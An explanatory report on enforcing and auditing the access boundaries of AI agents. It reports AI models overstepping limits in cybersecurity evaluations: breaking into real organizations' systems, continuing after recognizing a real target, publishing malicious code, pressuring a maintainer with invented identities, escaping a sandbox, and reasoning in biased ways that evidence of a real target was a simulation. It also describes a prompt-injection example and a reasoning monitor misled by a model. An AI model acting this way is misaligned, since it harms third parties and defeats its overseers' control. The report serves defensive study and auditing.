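| Files it can change | The photo folder |
| Network addresses | None |

The operating system or the software that manages the sandbox enforces these rules in three steps:

1. **Start in isolation.** It starts the program with access only to the listed resources.
2. **Intercept.** When the program tries to open a file or connect to an address, it compares the target with the lists.
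3. **Permit or refuse.** A request for the password file fails, whether an attacker, a programming error or the model's own plan caused it.

The software has to check the real target, not just the name in the request, because a shortcut in the photo folder could point to the password file. Zhou and Zhang describe ZTAC, which identifies the object a request refers to, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object. They also describe AgentBound, which confines the programs that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol, and ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests. Both cover actions that a check on the agent's tool calls might miss.

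Lists of permitted network addresses are less precise than rules about tool calls. If the household assistant may connect only to the mail and calendar servers, it can still leak data through either one. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't stop an injected instruction from making the agent send private data in an ordinary-looking message. A service at a permitted address can also forward data elsewhere, as a Microsoft Teams service did in the EchoLeak attack.

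A single attack success rate for sandboxes would mean little, because the rate depends on each sandbox's lists. The renaming program could finish every task without network access, and would then have no direct way to send the photos out. A research assistant under the same rules would be just as secure but could do almost none of its work. Sandboxes therefore suit narrow programs best, and a broad agent also needs checks on its tool calls and data. These conclusions assume that the isolation has no flaw and that the program has no other route to the same files.

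### Limits written only in a prompt

An owner can add a rule such as "never reveal private data" to the prompt in a few seconds, without any connector or label. But the same model reads both the rule and the attacker's text, so the protection depends on which one it follows. The test by Millstone and colleagues suggests that, even without an attacker, such rules do little to keep protected data from reaching the model. Six rules in the prompt reduced exact disclosures in the agents' answers from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still entered the model's context in 52.1% of trials, compared with 55.1% without the rules.

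A second model that reviews the answers acts too late for the same reason. Millstone and colleagues added such a reviewer to agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Security failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer saw the text only after the tools had returned data or made changes. Enforcement at the tools reduced the rate to 0% for the same model.

A prompt can also describe a limit incorrectly, including what the network allows. The agent may then believe it has no access when it does, or the reverse.

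Prompts are still useful for things that outside software can't check well. Progent doesn't examine written answers, and no simple rule can determine whether a reply to the plumber is tactful or reveals too much by implication. A prompt can also tell the agent what the enforcing software will refuse, so it doesn't waste steps on blocked calls. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, instructions to prefer the least privileged tool reduced unnecessary use of powerful ones.

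The prompt seems to add little protection against the failures that outside enforcement already covers. With enforcement in place, agents using Sonnet 4.6 had security failures in 1.0% of trials without the six rules and in none with them. That difference is too small to show that the rules helped.

### What enforcement costs

Stricter rules can stop legitimate work. Millstone and colleagues measured this by adding protections one at a time to agents that used Sonnet 4.6 and had the six rules in their prompt:

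| Protection | Trials without a security failure | Tasks fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on calls and records | 46.7% | 75.1% |
| Also removes sensitive fields | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| Also masks other fields and limits changes | 88.6% | 65.7% |
| Also masks sensitive patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% |

The first addition prevented failures in nearly 23% of trials but reduced the share of tasks fulfilled by about 5 percentage points. The last one caused no measurable reduction. The effect on task completion therefore depends on the particular control, and a well-targeted one can have little effect. Ji and colleagues report that another design, IsolateGPT, which puts each tool in its own compartment, lowered task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of cases when tasks needed several tools. They were comparing it with their own system, SEAgent, which they say completed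 as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

Writing the policies also takes work. FIDES needs labels for every source before the agent starts. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement needs a description of the data each tool returns, which most tools lack. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers, only 234 of which had one. Somebody has to write the missing descriptions and update them whenever a service changes. A household is unlikely to do this, so in practice the mail provider or the assistant's developer would have to.

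Approval requests shift some of this work to the user. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for one coding agent's prompts, which gives designers reason not to rely on users to catch a bad request. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. If the household assistant handled 50 requests a day with three updates each, its owner would still get nine questions a day, and after approving a hundred of them might not read the next one closely.

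Asking fewer and more specific questions should help. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that let users save a decision to allow, ask or deny, so that the same question isn't repeated. An approval should also apply to one exact action. If the owner approves an email to the plumber, the assistant shouldn't be able to change the text or the recipient before sending it. Millstone and colleagues recommend reviewing the policy when approval requests increase, since the rules may no longer fit the work.

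### Broad access, or access widened task by task

The case for broad access is that people give a general assistant goals and leave the steps to it. When the owner asks it to sort out the plumber, nobody knows whether it will need an old invoice, the building manager's address or the partner's calendar. A narrow policy will sometimes exclude something the assistant needs. The assistant then fails or interrupts the owner, who may grant far more access than necessary just to get the job done. Parkinson and colleagues favour narrow access but acknowledge this problem.

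They propose that an agent begin with little access and borrow more when a task requires it, an idea they call *elastic least privilege*. In the household, it would work like this:

1. **Set the limits.** The owner chooses what the assistant always has, such as permission to read the calendar, and the most it may ever borrow.
2. **Request.** The assistant asks for a further permission, such as sending mail to the plumber.
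3. **Price.** Software outside the model charges the request to a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions cost more, as do repeated requests.
4. **Lend.** If the request is within the limits and the budget, the assistant gets the permission for a fixed period.
5. **Return.** The permission ends when the period does, when the budget runs out or when the assistant gives it up.

The price also rises as the assistant approaches a forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues take that combination from Meta's Rule of Two. If φ is the share of the rule's three properties that the session would have, the cost is multiplied by:

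s = 1/(1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one property and 3 when it has two. The software refuses any request that would give the session the full set. A session keeps a property even after the permission that gave rise to it ends.

Under this rule, broad access can make an assistant less useful. If the household assistant reads the whole mailbox, it takes in both untrusted and sensitive messages, so it can't reply to the plumber in that session. If it reads only the plumber's messages, and the owner hasn't classed them as sensitive, it can still get temporary permission to reply. In the FIDES results, keeping untrusted text away from the planning model similarly let it finish more tasks under strict rules.

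Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. The weights are administrative choices and don't measure the probability of harm. A model wouldn't conserve its budget by default, so its developers would have to make using less of it part of the model's goal. An attacker could also make the assistant use up its budget on useless requests, so that the plumber wouldn't get a reply even though the data stayed protected.

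Broad access is easier to justify when the assistant can't do much with what it reads. The owner could let it search the whole mailbox in a session where it can't send mail, change the calendar or request web pages, as long as the app that displays its answers doesn't load outside images. The assistant could find the old invoice, and the owner could copy the relevant line into a new session that can write to the plumber.

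## Cases in which the real boundary differed from the stated one

The household assistant can safely read the whole mailbox only if its session actually prevents it from sending anything. In July 2026, Anthropic found that in some of its own safety tests, such a limit had existed only in the prompt.

### Tests that should have been offline

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes *capture-the-flag* exercises in which the internet was mistakenly left accessible. These exercises measure how well a model can attack computers. Evaluators hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on a machine in a practice network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic stated in every prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. However, the environments belonged to Irregular, an outside company that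 helps Anthropic test its models, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the internet connection open without either of them knowing. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

Anthropic started looking for such errors because of an incident at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organization, and the earliest dated from April. When Anthropic announced the incidents on 30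 July, it had made contact with two of the three organizations, and neither had detected the activity.

The review covered all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it did. Six runs out of that total is about 4 in 100,000, but because of what the total includes, this figure doesn't measure how often a model with an unexpected connection attacks a real target.

The count was also too low because the AI agents Anthropic used for the search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses,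 and Claude reviewed those more closely. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of the fourth incident to 9 September.

The four incidents involved seven runs, all in environments from the same partner. The prompt's statement about internet access was therefore already wrong in January, but nobody noticed until late July. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and reported on 31 August that it found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

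### How three models responded to signs of a real target

The three incidents in the July announcement involved different models, which behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What happened | After signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | It recognized in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
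| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious code in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it | It considered that the internet might be real, then concluded that it was simulated |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Only the newest model, which was internal, stopped on its own. Anthropic warned against reading much into this because these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. Each model had a different exercise and saw different evidence.

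Later tests support that caution. Anthropic's researchers replayed the internal model's run from around the point where it recognized a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original stop may have been lucky. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

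A model's age doesn't explain the differences either. Anthropic's September assessment was most critical of Mythos 5, although Opus 4.7 is older. Opus 4.7 had assumed that the real company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

### Internet access granted on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem that same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. The developers' misuse filters were off, as in Anthropic's tests, because AISI wanted to measure everything the models could do.

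In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had put the network boundary where it meant to, but it hadn't told the agents which uses of the internet were off limits, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with safety training. It had expected the agents to download tools and leave strangers alone, but hadn't written this into the prompt or enforced it in the network settings.

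AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran, so the team relied on general security monitoring.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places in 9 of that model's 43 runs (21%). The other two came from one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because separate runs influenced each other by exchanging information over the open internet. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had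 left.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task can be solved within its intended scope. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could only succeed by going beyond that scope. The prompt doesn't fully explain why agents did this, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed.

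### Four causes

The openings in these cases had four causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| An opening nobody knew of | The test environments used by Anthropic | Checking the connection before each evaluation |
| Access granted without a clear scope | AISI's challenge | Written limits and narrower network access |
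| A flaw in the barrier | OpenAI's test environment | Stronger isolation and a second layer behind it |
| A resource left unprotected by its owner | Real systems that the Claude models entered | Better security on the owner's side |

Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would have revealed the first problem in minutes. The same check might have missed the problem in OpenAI's environment, where the way out was a flaw that nobody had discovered.

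The fourth cause is largely outside the tester's control. Anthropic reports that its models got in through basic weaknesses, such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. A weak password puts a system within reach of any agent that can connect to it, even though it doesn't give the agent permission to enter. The household's photo archive has the same problem because its password is in a shared folder, and the assistant's developer can only limit where the assistant goes.

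Three of the causes were present in Anthropic's incidents. The connection was open, the prompts didn't say which systems were in scope, and the organizations had left weaknesses in their defences. A closed connection alone would have kept the models away from those organizations. Stronger passwords would have protected some targets, but a model that scans thousands of addresses can move on to the next one.

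### Operational failure or poor judgement

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. CyberScoop reported that the company blamed its test setup and oversight, not a model acting on its own. Anthropic argued that because it had told the models they were offline, they could reasonably treat everything they found as part of the exercise. Practice networks often include realistic details, so a realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that a target is real.

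In September, Anthropic revised this view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements. It now attributed the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident by itself, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly done this in only three cases. The same model could therefore recognize these signs but mostly failed to do so during the task.

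The researchers also changed what the model saw just before it committed to its plan. When there were stronger signs of a real internet, the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the code by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

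These tests have weaknesses. The replays began partway through the run, so the model may have been continuing a pattern already in its context. Other language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for signs of doubt that it hadn't written down, but considers those results inconclusive.

AISI's case adds to the evidence against Mythos 5. AISI had openly given the model internet access, so a false statement that the model was offline can't explain what it did. But AISI couldn't establish when its agents recognized that their actions were real, and it accepts that its own design choices partly enabled those actions.

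The operational explanation is stronger for the internal research model. Its intended target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model had a task it couldn't finish and no approved way to stop. When the researchers replayed the run with an option to end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. Its judgement was still biased, since it read much of the evidence of a real internet as evidence of a simulation. Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to excuse because it recognized a real company and attacked it anyway, although the shared name and the missing scope made that mistake easier to make.

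A model's judgement and its environment can both contribute to the same incident, but fixing one doesn't have the same effect as fixing the other. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better judgement has so far only made such behaviour less common. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The 30% may overstate the danger, because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test. Judgement matters most when a barrier has an undiscovered flaw, because it may then be the only remaining protection for real systems.

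Most of this evidence comes from the company that built the models, although its conclusions became less favourable to it as the work continued. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks. A METR report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026, but it concerns the company's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

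### Anthropic's changes and its rules for partners

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If the configuration was wrong, little else would stop a model. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations, moved high-risk internal ones to stronger sandboxes, and added software that watches for attempts to leave the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

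Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find that models had made use of various configuration errors, so such errors were not confined to the partner's environments. None of these errors led to a compromise of outside systems.

Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows. By default, the environment may connect only to the service that runs the model, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. Before the main runs, they should confirm that the task can be solved and have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision. During a run, a monitor given the exercise's scope should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside that scope.

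A monitor's reliability also depends on what it reads. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that the environment was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. A record of network connections would not have had this weakness, since it doesn't depend on the model's account of its environment.

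Every prompt must now state which targets and actions are in scope, and Anthropic wants these limits worded as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The older wording is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open.

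But an instruction can lose its effect during a long task. In replays of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated once at the start could be hundreds of actions old when it mattered. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that stating the rules reduced boundary crossings by 68% to 96% in a later Anthropic test with deliberately weakened sandboxes. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless states in its managed agents documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to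 limit network access to the destinations an agent needs.

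## How a boundary is audited

An audit of an operational boundary compares the declared boundary with the actual one and assigns someone to close each difference. Nobody made that comparison for Anthropic's test environments, where the prompts said there was no internet access but the connection was open. Much of the work requires no knowledge of machine learning, because it involves checking logins, network settings and physical access.

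### An audit of the household assistant

Suppose the household assistant's owner connected it to a doorbell camera in March and pressed "remove" in the assistant's app in April. The app deleted the doorbell from its settings page but didn't cancel the access token, and the doorbell company still accepts it. The owner now hires an auditor, who knows nothing about the doorbell and works through seven steps:

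1. **Obtain the declared boundary.** The auditor collects the settings page, the developer's documents, the owner's written instructions and the robot's map, and writes each limit on its own line.
2. **List what exists.** The list covers identities, tools, scopes, network routes, sensors and zones. The doorbell company's page of connected apps still names the assistant.
3. **Work out the actual reach.** The auditor draws the access graph and follows its arrows. The token leads to 60 days of recordings.
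4. **Compare.** The recordings appear in the actual reach but not in the declared boundary.
5. **Attempt actions that ought to fail.** The auditor requests a recording with the assistant's token, and the doorbell company supplies it.
6. **Read the logs.** The doorbell company's log shows 11 downloads since April. A daily summary that the owner set up in March had kept running.
7. **Record the differences.** The auditor writes down the evidence, the cause and the people who must act.

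The auditor would have missed the token in the second step if they had checked only the assistant's settings page, which no longer listed the doorbell. Each service has its own list of the programs that can access it, so the auditor should check those lists too.

The comparison should also match every written limit with the control that enforces it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the instruction files that developers write for agents. Between 84% and 96% of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the surrounding software. The owner's instruction "never open mail from the bank" also has no matching control.

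For each attempt in the fifth step, the auditor should send the forbidden request directly, with the assistant's credentials, because the model might decline to make a request that the service would accept. The auditor should also send a permitted request by the same route, because if the service is down, the forbidden request will fail and the failure will look like a refusal.

An auditor tests a physical limit by trying to make the system cross it. If a robot is barred from a nursery, for example, the auditor stands beside it and orders it in. The auditor then switches the robot off, carries it to another room and tries again, because the keep-out zone works only if the robot can locate itself correctly. To test an outward channel, the auditor can try to send a harmless message through it to their own address. A refusal shows only that one route was closed at that moment, so other routes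 to the same place need separate tests.

The entry for the doorbell might look like this:

| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Declared | No doorbell access since April |
| Actual | A valid token that opens 60 days of recordings |
| Evidence | A successful test request and 11 downloads in the log |
| Cause | "Remove" deletes the setting but leaves the token valid |
| Owner's task | Cancel the token at the doorbell company today |
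| Developer's task | Make "remove" cancel the token, within 30 days |
| Final check | The auditor repeats the request and expects a refusal |

The owner's task fixes the problem in one home. Any other household that has removed a device may have the same problem until the developer changes the app.

### Records of what an agent did

The doorbell company's log shows that the assistant downloaded recordings, but not what the assistant then did with them. For that, the auditor needs records from the software around the model, which Shah and Kathrotia call the *harness*. They propose that the harness write a record each time information moves between the model's context, the conversation history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. They distinguish eight such transfers:

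| Transfer | Household example | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The assistant reads an email | The source and whether it is trusted |
| Context assembly | The software loads the owner's rules and saved memories | Which versions it loaded, and which control enforces each rule |
| Compaction | The software shortens a long conversation to a summary | Which of the owner's constraints survived |
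| Memory write | The assistant saves the plumber's usual day | Where the claim came from |
| Consolidation | The software merges old memories | The sources, and any entries it withdrew |
| Action | The assistant sends an email | The tool, its arguments, the approval and how often the assistant has used that approval |
| Rollback | The software undoes a failed task | Which saved states it restored, and which effects remain |
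| Delegation | The assistant gives a search to another agent | The task, the permissions it passed on and the result |

A log of tool calls covers only the "action" row. Suppose the assistant reads a recipe page that contains a hidden instruction to email the owner's shopping history to a stranger. The page is long, so the software summarizes the conversation and drops the owner's rule against writing to strangers. The assistant saves part of the page as a memory, and a week later loads that memory and sends the email. The tool log would show an ordinary email. With all eight kinds of record, an auditor could trace the email through the memory to the recipe page and find the summary that dropped the rule.

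Rules seem to be lost this way often. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summarizing software kept on average only 17% of users' constraints. They also cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times, so the monitor couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones and flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

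Each record contains a *hash*, a short string computed from the contents of the record before it. This makes tampering visible, because if someone later edits a record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. The hashes protect the log against the agent, which can't write to the store, but not against an operator who can rewrite the whole store and recompute every hash. Shah and Kathrotia leave that case out of scope, but it matters in an audit because the operator is often the party under examination. A simple remedy is to send the latest hash to an outsider every day.

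Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half harmless and half with a planted fault. The faults included hidden instructions, lost constraints and approvals that an agent reused after a rollback.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard activity traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
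| Transfer records, checks without a model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The same two people designed the records and chose the faults, which correspond closely to the fields in the records. The high scores therefore show that the fields work as intended, but not how many unforeseen failures they would reveal. The results with fields removed are more useful for deciding which fields to keep. Without the links between inputs and outputs, the records identified the faulty step in only 48.3% of faulty runs. Without approvals and saved-state identifiers, they identified it in 65.0%.

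Records take little storage. They averaged 524 bytes each, so 1,000 transfers take about half a megabyte. If the household assistant made 1,000 transfers a day, a year of records would take about 190 megabytes. Agents that work from screenshots need far more, from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per 1,000 transfers, because the images themselves have to be saved in case the screen changes and can't be fetched again.

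Full records also create a second copy of the household's private information. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers in a scrambled form and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. They acknowledge that an agent might act through a channel the harness doesn't log, and that an attacker might flood the log with events. The auditor should therefore compare the assistant's records with those of the services it used. If the doorbell company's records show 11 downloads and the assistant's log shows none, the assistant has a route that its log doesn't cover.

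### Records for a vehicle or robot

A robotaxi permit may say where a car can drive, but only a record of the journey shows where it went and in what conditions. For the hospital shuttle from the section on vehicles, a useful record would contain at least these entries:

| Entry | What it lets an auditor determine |
|---|---|
| Versions of the map, software and operational design domain | Which limits applied on that day |
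| Estimated position and its uncertainty | Where the software placed the shuttle |
| Camera images or another independent measurement | Whether that estimate was right |
| Rain, light and link delay, with the limits in force | Whether each condition was within its range |
| Each change of driving mode, with its cause | Why the shuttle slowed, stopped or asked for help |
| Commands to the motors and brakes, and the measured movement | Whether the decision or the machinery was at fault |
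| The remote operator's view and commands | What a person knew and did |

The independent measurement matters because a record can repeat the vehicle's mistake, as the drone's log did in the geofence example. The entries also need a common clock. If the camera timestamps its images half a second late, the shuttle could seem to have braked before a pedestrian appeared. At 20 km/h, the shuttle covers 2.8 metres in that half second.

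The recorder should save video of the minutes around any departure from the permitted conditions, as well as around crashes. Keeping video only from crashes would save space, but it would have lost most of the evidence about Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions. It is also worth keeping some randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving, because a departure that the software doesn't notice won't trigger a recording.

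For an indoor robot, the record should also list every door, lift and charger it used. It should show which images left the building, because a robot that never entered the nursery may still have sent out a picture of it.

### How many records to read

In Anthropic's first search, 6 of 141,006 evaluation runs had reached a real organization's systems. Suppose an auditor with the same records had read only a random share, *f*, of the runs. The chance of including at least one of the six is:

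1 − (1 − f)⁶

The six runs belonged to three incidents, one with four runs and two with a single run each. The chance of including at least one run from every incident is much lower:

(1 − (1 − f)⁴) × f × f

| Share read | Runs read | At least one affected run | All three incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Below 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |
| 99% | 139,596 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

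An auditor who reads half of the runs will almost certainly learn that something is wrong, but will probably miss at least one of the affected organizations. That might be acceptable if the auditor only needs to know whether the boundary has an opening, because one case is enough to start a full search, but not if the auditor has to warn everyone affected.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognizes every affected run on reading it. If the auditor recognizes only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a 10% sample falls from 47% to 26%. The figures also depend on sampling from a complete set of records, which Anthropic's first search lacked.

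Sampling works well for common faults. If 5% of runs used a login with too many rights, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such run. For rare and serious events, the auditor needs to check every run automatically, then read the flagged runs more closely. The automated check can be simple, such as a search of the network records for any address outside the permitted list. Even if it wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs, the auditor would have about 1,400 to read.

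An automated check can miss events too, and a random sample of the runs it passed can show whether it misses many. Random selection also keeps the operator from choosing which logs the auditor sees. Both uses work even if the sample contains none of the six rare runs.

### When an audit lapses

An audit describes a system on the day of the examination. The owner could connect a new account the next morning, and the auditor's list would be out of date. Different changes call for different parts of the audit:

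| Change | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The assistant can submit web forms | The access graph and the attempts on outward channels |
| New partner | Another company takes over the mail connector | The list of identities and the partner's own settings |
| New location | The family moves house | The robot's zones, sensors and network |
| Wider right | A read-only login can now send mail | The graph and every route that ends in sending |
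| New model | The developer replaces the language model | Tests of behaviour and of what the model could newly obtain |

The last change leaves the operational boundary where it was, but it can enlarge the system's reachable capabilities.

Sharkey and colleagues want an audit before any expansion of access. The changes they list include new plugins, interfaces and guardrails, as well as release to more users. The audit would contain a risk assessment, scenario planning and tests, in proportion to the system's capabilities and access. They also want systems released in stages, first to trusted researchers and later to the public, with an audit before each stage.

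Access may change too often for every change to be audited. The household assistant might handle 50 requests a day, and several may need a new permission. If each new permission took even an hour to audit, the assistant would be delayed for hours every day. Sharkey and colleagues were concerned with catastrophic risks, so they presumably wouldn't require a full audit before a household assistant opens a recipe folder. But a coding agent at a large company can gain new access just as often, and the stakes there may be high.

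An auditor can examine a retrieval database once if its contents are fixed, but a database that grows while the system runs needs constant auditing. The owner's mailbox also keeps growing, because strangers add to it every day. An auditor therefore can't approve its contents and has to approve the channel through which messages arrive instead.

One workable approach is to audit the widest access the assistant may ever have. Software can then compare each later change with that limit, much as Progent compares a new policy with the old one, and a change that stays within the limit needs no new audit. Temporary permission to write to the plumber would stay within it, but a connection to a bank account would require a new audit. The limit has to exclude dangerous combinations of permissions as well as dangerous individual ones.

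The comparison doesn't detect changes that leave the assistant's list of rights the same, such as new files in a shared folder, so an audit should also have an expiry date.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar mix of checks for AI companies. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would track settings that change from day to day. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and would lapse or be downgraded when they changed. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts haven't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

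### Who audits, and what they can see

An owner can inspect a household assistant's accounts in an afternoon, but an outsider needs an AI company's permission to see its test environments, and the company may show only what reflects well on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on the company's own claims. The cost estimates for these levels are rough and date from January 2026.

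| Level | Duration | What the auditors can see | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, and limited internal information about one system | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample |
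| AAL-3 | Several years | All systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Auditors at AAL-1 take most of the company's statements at face value, so they would probably have accepted that Anthropic's test environments were offline. Auditors at AAL-2 repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, and they could have found the open connection by trying it, though probably not by reading a small sample of old logs. The environments belonged to another company, so full access to Anthropic's own records might not have included the network settings, and an auditor of boundaries therefore also needs the right to inspect partners.

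Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the time, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their proposal covers much more than access, including misuse, model theft and how a company makes decisions.

Deep access is risky because an auditor who holds a copy of a company's secrets can lose it. Proposed safeguards include working on the company's premises, using monitored laptops and having separate teams that each see only part of the material. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do.

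The auditor should also have no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar individual auditors from holding a financial interest in the company and require a waiting period before anyone moves between the audit firm and the company. An audit firm shouldn't depend heavily on one client, and its fee shouldn't depend on its findings. Even under these rules, an auditor chosen by the company may hope to be chosen again, so at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have more work if companies adopted it. Their interest is a reason to seek other estimates of what audits at each level cost and find, though it isn't an argument against independent audits.

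### What EU law provides as a yardstick

An auditor needs a declared boundary to compare the system with, and a vague one makes the comparison useless. The EU AI Act requires some providers to write one. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider states this in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional or sales material. If the household assistant's manual limited it to appointments but the provider advertised it as able to run the whole home, an auditor would have to consider both.

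The Act also covers *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, an owner might connect a work account by mistake. A provider therefore can't assume that everyone will stay inside the declared boundary.

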